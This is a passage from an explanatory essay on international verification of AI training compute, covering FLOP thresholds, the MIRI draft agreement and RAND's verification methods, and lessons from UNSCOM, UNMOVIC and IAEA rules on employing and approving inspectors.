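# Disputes over inspectors, inspection teams and access in verifying AI training compute

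## What a compute inspection checks and why people are needed

Verifying AI training compute means having outsiders check how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). Several laws already attach duties to that number, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would cap it. Enforcing a cap across borders would require compute audits, in which outsiders test what developers and data-centre operators report about their chips and training runs. No international body carries out such audits today. The closest experience comes from arms control, where inspectors have visited missile plants, chemical plants and nuclear sites for decades, and governments have often disputed who the inspectors were, who picked them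 and what they could look at.

### Training compute and the rules that use it

An AI model consists of its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without having paid for the training.

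AI models are trained and run on specialised processors called AI chips. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A data centre supplies thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. *AI scaling*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in use worldwide in 2025, so an inspectorate (the body that employs or assigns the inspectors) could not limit its inspections to the best-known laboratories.

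Regulators would rather know what a model can do than how many operations went into it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the example treaty text of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the MIRI draft agreement). They say they would prefer a limit on capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate FLOP in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats compute as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold triggers notification and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny help decide which safeguards follow.

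The European Union's AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The American AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, used 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, which gives some idea of inspectors' workload.

Compute has become a weaker guide to capability since legislators chose these numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training (the long first phase of training, on general data) made up 90 to 99 percent of total compute when the AI Act was drafted. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data and to train models in reasoning after pre-training, and current rules often don't count it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better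 algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability threefold every year. An inspectorate that wanted to hold capability steady would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips.

### The 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") and requires permission for runs between 10²² FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no permission. Before a run that needs permission starts, the government concerned must report it to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and give that office's staff supervised access to the training code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China then check that the code uses only approved techniques. Training may begin only after both countries' inspectors approve it in writing.

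Further training of an existing model has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Many models from before the agreement would already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and a ban on using the ones whose weights anyone can download would be unworkable.

These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

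The draft also contains a limit on hardware. Any networked or co-located set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The reasoning behind the number 16 rests on a simple product:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time*

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Sixteen of them could in theory perform 3.2 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second. In real training, chips spend time waiting for data, so the authors assume 50 percent utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. This reduces the rate to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, somebody with 16 undeclared chips could reach 10²² operations, the level that requires monitoring, in some 630,000 seconds, or 7.3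 days. Reaching the Strict Threshold, the prohibited level, would be impractical because it is a hundred times higher and would take two years.

Inspectors can learn little about compliance from counting the chips at a large site. A developer using 100,000 H100s at the same rate would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, but the chips may be there legally, running a finished model for customers (inference). Whether the operator has complied depends on what the chips did and for how long.

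### What outsiders can see and what they must enter to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute were what the operator said they were, and that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. In practice, an inspector would test four kinds of claim.

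| Claim | Evidence from outside the site | Evidence that needs entry |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Buildings, power draw, press reports, sales records, intelligence | Confirmation that the declared chips are in the declared building |
| How many there are, and of what type | Rough estimates from power use and purchases | A physical count, serial numbers, the cabling between chips |
| What they ran | Weak clues from power, heat and network traffic | Code, data, logs, interviews with staff |
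| For how long | Periods of high power use | Logs checked against measurements inside the site |

Location is the easiest thing to check, at least for large sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find small sites, they rely on domestic authorities, who can demand reports from owners, go through distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Every government would also file a register of its clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days, so that inspectors could check their counts against it.

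Evidence about how chips are used is much poorer from outside the data center. The paper compares the problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants and could weigh departing vehicles and, in some cases, X-ray them. Missiles are large and have to leave by the gate, but a training run produces no such object, so a verifier at the fence would have only electricity, heat and network traffic as evidence.

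Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Earlier, Anthropic had contacted the writer Ethan Mollick to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and the blogger Simon Willison recorded Mollick's correction.

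In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread opened the next day, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess at the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 series. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active weight per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nesov had worked backwards from prices and likely profit margins to 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens per weight, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new guess was 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two plausible changes of assumption cut the total to about a quarter and moved the model from above the 10²⁶ line to below it. A government could not fairly accuse a rival of a violation on such weak evidence, and it could just as easily miss one.

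Training with 10²⁶ FLOP still takes a site that intelligence services could probably find. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the 16-chip calculation, 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months, and 1,000 would need more than three years. This suggests that it is premature to conclude, as others in the thread did, that strong models now need so little compute that covert projects would escape any agreement based on counting it. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in two years about 1,000 chips could reach the same capability in roughly four months, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would notice a project of that size.

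### Why instruments do not yet replace inspectors

If chips could reliably report their own work, most disputes over inspectors would no longer matter. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers that might make verification reliable. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices, namely network taps and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

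They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. The human layers need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

Scher and colleagues say that remote monitoring today probably has security holes that a chip's owner could exploit, and that an owner could also decline to install the necessary software. Until the technology matures, they think a large cluster must either be monitored continuously on site or be switched off, with someone confirming that the chips stay off. They adopt an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms need two to five more years of development. Sensors and reruns of declared training could take over part of the inspector's work sooner, but someone both sides trust still has to install the equipment and make sure that nobody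 has tampered with it.

### Two fears

The inspectorate fears that an inspected party (the state or company whose site or records the inspectors examine) might conceal its activity by keeping an undeclared data centre, splitting its chips into lots of fewer than 16, moving them before each visit, or passing off a training run as inference. According to the MIRI draft's commentary, China and the United States will each assume from the start that the other is hiding chips.

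The inspected party fears spying. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and code and data can be nearly as valuable because a competitor could learn from them how to build the next one. A data centre may also hold customers' records or military work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. They would bar inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility, and would allow foreign inspectors less physical access at sites that matter to national security.

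Both fears can be sincere because the same evidence gives rise to both. The training code that shows an inspector how many operations a run will take also shows the methods that made the run efficient. Even the total is sensitive. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure of 4 December, cites Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that laboratories usually withhold such figures for competitive reasons and that publishing them had a downside. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. A competitor who knows the FLOP total and can test the finished model can roughly estimate that advantage, so even an honest company has reason to protect the number that a compute audit is meant to establish.

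An outsider cannot tell from a refusal whether a party is protecting a trade secret or hiding a training run. Both kinds of party will give the same reason for keeping an inspector out, and the evidence that would distinguish them is inside the site. A similar problem can arise even when a company invites scrutiny. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to examine internal data and interview Anthropic's researchers about the speed of the company's progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that the company "redacted a lot" of the resulting report, because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing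 would have given the same one.

Refusing to admit an inspector is stronger evidence of cheating when honest parties rarely refuse. If cheats refuse nine times in ten and honest parties eight times in ten, a refusal multiplies the odds of cheating by only 9/8. If honest parties refused one time in ten, it would multiply the odds by nine. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat non-cooperation as a sign of violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. That presumption is fair only if the rules protect secrets well enough that honest parties seldom need to refuse.

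Human inspectors make confidential information harder to protect. A treaty can require a measuring device to stay in the building, but inspectors will leave remembering what they saw. The engineers best able to recognise a disguised training run are also best able to recognise a valuable new method, so the inspected party has the most reason to object to the people the inspectorate most wants to send.

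### Where matters stand in December 2026

No treaty limits training compute, and no international body has the right to inspect it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Barbados that states should develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). His term ends at the end of the year, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but its task is to assess the evidence for governments.

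The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have shown little interest. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-stage slowdown that would begin with independent evaluators inside AI companies and end with some international coordination that included China. President Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That same month Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation.

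Only a few research proposals exist. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts large training runs and inspects the chips. Baker and colleagues at RAND describe a range of verification methods that could support many different rules, without prescribing a treaty. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers looked at building controls into the chips themselves. Plan A, as participants in the December forum thread summarise it, would make advances in training methods public and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them.

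## Deciding who employs the inspectors

An employer pays the inspector, decides on promotion and often reads the findings first, so an inspected party has good reason to ask who the employer is. Governments have tried three main arrangements: sending their own officials to inspect one another, giving the work to an international organisation with permanent staff, and lending employees to an international body for a time (secondment), usually while continuing to pay them. Secondment, which looks like a cheap compromise between the other two, led to a long dispute over the inspectors' loyalties in Iraq in the 1990s. The Iraqi government's doubts about those loyalties turned out to be partly justified.

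### What governments have usually chosen

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chemical weapons inspectors work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs about 100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities.

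*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines how common each model is in arms control. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties rely on the parties inspecting each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from a new or existing institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties.

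They explain the difference partly by the number of arrangements needed. If every pair among *n* states arranged its own inspections, there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrangements: one for two states, 45 for ten and 18,528 for 193. A common secretariat avoids this, and they also think its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

I would not read too much into the percentages, a careful negotiator might say, and there are several reasons to agree.

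The analysis counts mechanisms rather than treaties, and treaties average three mechanisms each, so a few elaborate treaties can dominate the figures. All the bilateral treaties it names are American-Soviet, so the 95 percent may largely reflect the habits of those two governments. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. The figures cover what negotiators agreed to, not whether the inspectors got in or found anything. They also do not separate staff on an institution's own payroll from staff on loan to it, which was the main issue in Iraq.

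### An inspectorate on loan

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told Arms Control Today in *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that governments lent much of the staff because the Council did not want a permanent bureaucracy. The borrowed staff signed contracts that gave them the same obligations as other UN field staff. Nobody expected them to be needed for long, but UNSCOM's inspections went on until 1998.

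Some of the skills UNSCOM needed were also hard to find outside governments. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in 1991 to help build a unit that could analyse aerial photographs. In an interview for Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, Ritter pointed out that the UN had no photo-interpretation centre and that the people who interpret U-2 spy plane images professionally work for intelligence services. When American agencies declined to provide more analysts, Ekeus let Ritter take the film to Israel, with Washington's written permission. Ritter insists that everyone on loan worked only for Ekeus, but Iraq could not check that and is unlikely to have regarded Israeli analysts as neutral.

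On 29 October 1997 Iraq decided to remove UNSCOM's Americans, and on 13 November it ordered them to leave immediately. Ekeus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, withdrew most of the staff and left a skeleton crew to look after the premises, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. He could instead have carried on with the other nationalities. The Security Council condemned the expulsion. Russia then negotiated the return of the full staff, including the Americans, and inspections resumed on 22 November.

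Butler's refusal to let Iraq choose among his staff had a downside. Two days before the expulsion, he had told reporters that Iraq had moved two fermenters out of the inspectors' sight and, by Iraq's own figures, could produce significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week. He said only that nobody could check whether it was doing so.

The truce lasted less than two months. On 13 January 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with a team led by Ritter, whom it called a spy, and complained that the team had too many Americans and Britons. Butler replied that the whole team had 44 members from 17 nations and Ritter's group had 31 from 12, according to Aita (1998), *UNSCOM Chairman Defends Weapons Inspector's Impartiality*, an article from the US government's news service. He said he chose teams according to the sites and the technical skills required. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan noted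 that the Commission had itself suggested a balance of nationalities in December, but insisted that the UN decided who took part. Butler was also arguing with Iraq over access to presidential sites, and he suspected that the complaint about nationality was a pretext.

### Counting nationalities

Iraq and UNSCOM never agreed on what to count. Butler told a press briefing on 11 November 1997 that UNSCOM had 180 staff of 35 nationalities in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain (United Nations, 1997). Chileans made up 22 percent, Americans 14, Britons 11, New Zealanders 9, Iraqis 6 and Australians 5. He added that Iraq's list of Americans to be expelled included people from Britain, Canada and Denmark.

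These figures make UNSCOM look less American than Iraq claimed, but they cover everyone, including bookkeepers in New York. Iraq cared about the people who entered its facilities and those who decided where to go. Butler asked whether Iraq's figures counted individuals, inspections per person or entries into the country, but he declined to exchange calculations, saying it was wrong to classify UN staff this way.

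The choice can change the share a great deal, even when nobody misreports anything. In the example below, the first row is based on Butler's figures, and the other rows are invented to illustrate this.

| What is counted | Americans | Total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 25 | 180 | 14% |
| Inspectors | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Entries into the country in a year | 120 | 300 | 40% |
| Team leaders | 5 | 10 | 50% |

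The third row assumes that each American inspector enters eight times a year and each of the others four times.

Counting nations is even less informative. If 16 of the 17 nations on the January team had sent one person each, the remaining nation would have supplied 28 of the 44 members, or 64 percent. There is no reason to think the team looked like this, but Butler's answer did not rule it out. An agreement that promises "balance" should therefore specify whether that means a balance of staff, inspectors, visits or leaders, and over what period.

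### What the intelligence services did

Iraq had long maintained that hostile governments were using UNSCOM for espionage. Reporters later described two eavesdropping operations, and the evidence for them differs.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraqi security units sent to coordinate the hiding of weapons. On 6 January 1999 Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that Annan had "only rumours", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Butler denied that UNSCOM had facilitated spying.

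The Clinton administration soon confirmed part of the story. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it said it had installed the interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. It gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that officials called this extra intelligence a byproduct. The officials argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same units guarded both the hidden weapons and Saddam Hussein.

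That explanation may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Ritter told the *Boston Globe*, in a report reposted by the Global Policy Forum, that his team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam Hussein's personal safety. But American, British and Israeli analysts were helping to interpret the recordings, and UNSCOM could not make their governments discard what they had learned.

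The second operation is more serious and less certain. On 2 March 1999, another article by Gellman (1999), based on documents and anonymous American officials, reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's cameras without its permission. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites remotely, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the relay stations hid antennas in them that could intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. At least two of the technicians who ran the system worked for the CIA's clandestine service.

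The US government neither confirmed nor denied this account. Ekeus said it could not be true because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed. Butler's spokesman said Butler knew nothing about it, though associates quoted Butler as saying privately that, if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The CIA had reportedly told Duelfer, so some of UNSCOM's management may have known.

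In July 2002 Ekeus went further, telling Swedish radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections and that the Americans had looked for information on Saddam Hussein's whereabouts, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). Iraq's ambassador to the UN promptly sent the interview to the Security Council with a letter, reproduced in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002).

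It also remains disputed whether the intelligence helped choose targets for the American and British air strikes of December 1998. Sellstrom, a former inspector, told reporters that information had reached the American and Israeli militaries, and that bombs hit some sites a week after inspectors checked them (NZ Herald). The timing suggests a link, but the United States had other ways of finding targets.

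Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, and the United States was using the inspectorate for its own purposes. Iraq's proposed limit on American inspectors would still have been a poor remedy, because the men who allegedly planted the antennas were maintenance technicians and the limit would not have covered them. One person who objected to the secrecy was himself an American, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, who was UNSCOM's director of operations. He clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge until Washington recalled him.

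As Moore's recall suggests, a government that lends people and intelligence can take them back, a weakness of secondment that has little to do with spying. In March 1998, according to press reports summarised in Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation*, Butler rejected a suggestion from US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright to remove Ritter from upcoming inspections. Washington and London then reportedly withdrew important intelligence support. American officials denied trying to tell Butler how to do his job. If the reports are right, Iraq and the United States, UNSCOM's biggest supporter, both tried to keep Ritter away from inspections within a three-month period.

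### Would other scientists have agreed?

Butler had a good reply to demands for more Russians and French on the staff. He said that honest scientists of any nationality would reach the same conclusions from the same data.

Some evidence supports this. In February 1998, international experts met Iraqi officials in Baghdad to review the nerve agent VX and missile warheads. They concluded unanimously that Iraq had not provided enough information to show that it had disarmed in those areas. But UNSCOM had assembled the experts, and they were answering its question of whether Iraq had accounted for everything.

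Inspectors' conclusions can depend on the question they are asked. Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, reviewed much of the same evidence and argued that Iraq had been effectively disarmed as early as 1997. Iraq had declared 13,500 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 12,747. Ritter thought the 753 missing shells hardly mattered, because a meaningful attack would take thousands of rounds. He reached this conclusion by asking whether Iraq still had a usable capability, not because he had changed nationality or found new shells.

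The search after the 2003 invasion found no weapons stockpiles, and David Kay, who led it, told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong", as quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. This does not refute the experts of 1998, who had said that Iraq's account was incomplete, not that the weapons existed. But it shows how easily governments can treat a finding that an account is incomplete as a finding that weapons exist.

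Butler's reply seems right about chemistry but too optimistic about judgement. It also doesn't address half of Iraq's complaint. Even if every scientist would have drawn the same conclusion from the data, it mattered who else received it.

### The replacement: UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees wherever possible instead of borrowing experts (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the recommendation did not come mainly from UNSCOM's opponents. In December the Security Council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman, Hans Blix, had previously run the IAEA.

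Blix's organisational plan, issued by the United Nations (2000), changed several things at once:

- The UN would pay the staff, who came under Article 100 of its Charter. They could not seek or receive instructions from any government.
- Experts paid by governments could serve only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.
- Recruitment would draw on the broadest possible geographical base. Specialists on call for particular inspections had to complete UNMOVIC's training first and would then receive UN contracts.
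- Governments could give intelligence to UNMOVIC through a single office, but UNMOVIC would give none back.

The ban on sending intelligence back was arguably more important than the new contracts. Ekeus said his borrowed staff already had the same formal duties as other UN field staff, so the legal promise of loyalty was not new. The new rules changed who paid inspectors, who could end their employment and where the information went.

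UNMOVIC trained its inspectors fairly thoroughly. Its fifth general course ran for nearly five weeks in Geneva in early 2002 and covered Iraq's weapons programmes, how to carry out inspections, inspectors' rights and duties, and Iraqi history, culture and religion (Blix (2002), in *Introductory lecture*). By the time UNMOVIC went to Iraq, it had 220 experts from 45 countries, and 80 were due to work from Baghdad at a time, according to Time's *The Task of the Inspectors*.

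None of this persuaded Iraq to admit inspectors. It dismissed UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM, and Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz repeated in April 2000 that inspectors would not return (Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*). They returned only in November 2002, under threat of war. Iraq also objected to the terms on which the Council would suspend sanctions, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it thought of the staffing. Still, employing the inspectors independently was not enough to secure access.

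Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, settled the argument over the composition of inspection teams. UNMOVIC and the IAEA would choose their own teams, and Iraq had no say in the mix of nationalities. The two bodies were to use the most qualified and experienced experts available.

By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, including many of the most experienced, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. In November 2002 the Carnegie Endowment (2002) urged Blix to add veterans of the earlier inspections, whose experience on the ground it called irreplaceable. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on recruitment and intelligence sharing might hinder inspections. A later version of its report, *Iraq*, mentions allegations that governments had not shared all their useful intelligence.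 Governments may well share less with a body that promises to give them nothing in return.

It is hard to tell how much this loss of experience mattered. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* noted that UNMOVIC had better equipment than UNSCOM, including instruments for testing suspicious sites on the spot. UNMOVIC also didn't report stockpiles that did not exist. But even novices would have found no stockpiles, because there were none, so Iraq in 2002 doesn't show whether UNMOVIC would have caught a competent cheat.

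### American and Chinese inspectors, or a standing body

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each monitored training run, and either side can demand changes first. The two governments would also supply auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations and would interview researchers. The Coalition Technical Body would have its own staff, but Scher and colleagues keep its role small because they expect each government to insist on verification based on its own analysis, and because they don't want to hamper existing intelligence work.

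For sites in the United States and China, a sensible starting point is for each government to employ the inspectors it sends to the other country. Neither government is likely to trust its security to an international official's judgement. Each would also have inspectors in the other's data centres, much as American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors in Utah, and would know that the other could retaliate in kind for obstruction or spying.

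The arrangement is no longer reciprocal when the training run is in France, India or the United Arab Emirates. Developers there would need written permission from two foreign governments, both home to competitors, and would get no right to inspect anything in return. If the two governments disagreed, the case could go to an Executive Council, but the council initially consists of the same two governments and acts only by consensus, so a deadlock would leave the run blocked.

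The draft also reverses UNMOVIC's rule on information. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, and may not filter it. The draft tells inspectors to protect sensitive information, but both countries' verification efforts would build on their intelligence services. The agreement would openly provide for what Iraq suspected and the United States partly denied, so nobody could claim to have been deceived. That may be acceptable to two powers that already spy on each other, but it is a lot to ask of other countries.

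Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new standing organisation with institutions modelled on the OPCW's. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Its inspectors would follow up anomalies, make routine visits to the largest facilities and respond to requests from states. The authors do not address whether the United States and China would agree to this, which is the main difficulty. Findings by neutral officials may be harder to dismiss, but UNMOVIC's history suggests that this will not stop a determined government.

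A standing body would also take time to build. UNMOVIC was still interviewing candidates for its core staff in June 2000, six months after the Council created it (UNMOVIC (2000)), although Iraq's refusal gave it little reason to hurry. An inspectorate would almost certainly need borrowed staff at first to check chip registers within the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline. UNSCOM's experience suggests that these loans should have a fixed end date, since a temporary arrangement can easily last seven years, and the MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary.

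A mixture of the two proposals looks better than either alone. American and Chinese inspectors could verify each other's sites, and international employees could inspect everyone else's. They would pass on their conclusions about compliance but not the underlying code and data. The United States and China might reject this because a hidden project in a third country would threaten them too. They could reasonably ask to observe some inspections in third countries, which is a smaller demand than a veto over every training run.

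Whatever the mixture, the rules on employment should cover technicians as well as inspectors. If the account of the hidden antennas is correct, UNSCOM's worst breach came through people who installed and maintained equipment. In a data centre, the person who fits a network tap may have a better chance to steal secrets than the person who reads the logs.

### Recruitment, pay and rival developers

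UNSCOM had to borrow experts from intelligence services because those services employed the people who could read spy-plane photographs. A compute inspectorate would have the same problem with AI companies, because most of the people who could recognise a disguised training run work for the companies that would be inspected or for their rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical researchers in total, and that only hundreds of them are critical to building the most advanced models.

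People with the expertise to inspect AI training are also expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at the bottom of their range, the engineers earn nearly four times as much as the best-paid inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives experienced people away, and that AI inspectors would have much better offers elsewhere than chemical weapons inspectors do.

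One hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is modest by the industry's standards. At the 2025 price implied by the MIRI draft, about $31,000 per H100, the chips in a single site with 100,000 of them would cost $3.1 billion. The harder problem is probably political, because governments would have to let an international body pay its inspectors several times what it pays comparable staff. The inspectorate could keep the high salaries for the few people who review training code, since counting chips and checking serial numbers takes care more than exceptional talent.

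Letting AI companies lend engineers at their own expense would be cheaper, but it would recreate UNSCOM's problem with companies in place of governments. UNMOVIC's plan applied Article 100 to guard against instructions from governments, but an engineer on leave from a developer may keep shares in the company and expect to return. A compute inspectorate would need to forbid pay, shares and promises of re-employment from any developer, and use unpaid experts only in rare cases, as Blix did.

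Permanent employment doesn't remove the conflict, because people leave. An inspector who has spent three years reading several companies' training code would be extremely valuable to any of them. The usual remedy is a waiting period before the inspector may join a developer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so after a two-year wait much of what a former inspector remembered would be out of date. But much of the inspector's expertise would also be out of date, and few good engineers would accept that unless the inspectorate kept paying them while they waited.

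## Approving and rejecting individual inspectors

Arms-control agreements usually let a state see the names of proposed inspectors in advance and reject some of them. The approval procedure is called designation, and a state's formal refusal of a named person, before or after approval, is called an objection. A state may have good reason to object, for example if an inspector has a criminal record or secretly works for a foreign government. But a state with something to hide can also use objections to exclude the few people who could find it.

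### From proposal to approval

An early version of the procedure appears in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a guide for negotiators that took legal effect only if an agreement adopted it. The Director General, who heads the agency, sends the state a proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or object. If it objects, whether then or later, the Director General proposes someone else. If the state keeps refusing and the Director General thinks this would impede inspections, the matter may go to the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency. A 1961 version repeated these rules.

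The IAEA had a procedure for rejecting inspectors before its Board had decided who should be one. One proposal would have limited the job to the agency's regular officials. Another would have let the inspected country, or a country that had supplied it with nuclear material, add an inspector of its choice to the team. The Board put off the decision.

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sign safeguards agreements based on a later IAEA model, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 9, the agency must get the state's consent to each inspector, and the state keeps the right to object at any time. The state still has 30 days to answer, but failing to answer does not count as consent, so the agency cannot assign the inspector there.

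The model Additional Protocol, which the agency introduced in 1997 to strengthen these agreements, reverses their rule on silence by counting it as acceptance. Under Article 11, as reproduced in IAEA (2026), the Director General tells the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector. The official may then inspect there unless the state objects within three months.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also treats silence as consent, but with a shorter deadline. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors and inspection assistants. A state that wants to reject someone on the list must object in writing within 30 days of acknowledging receipt.

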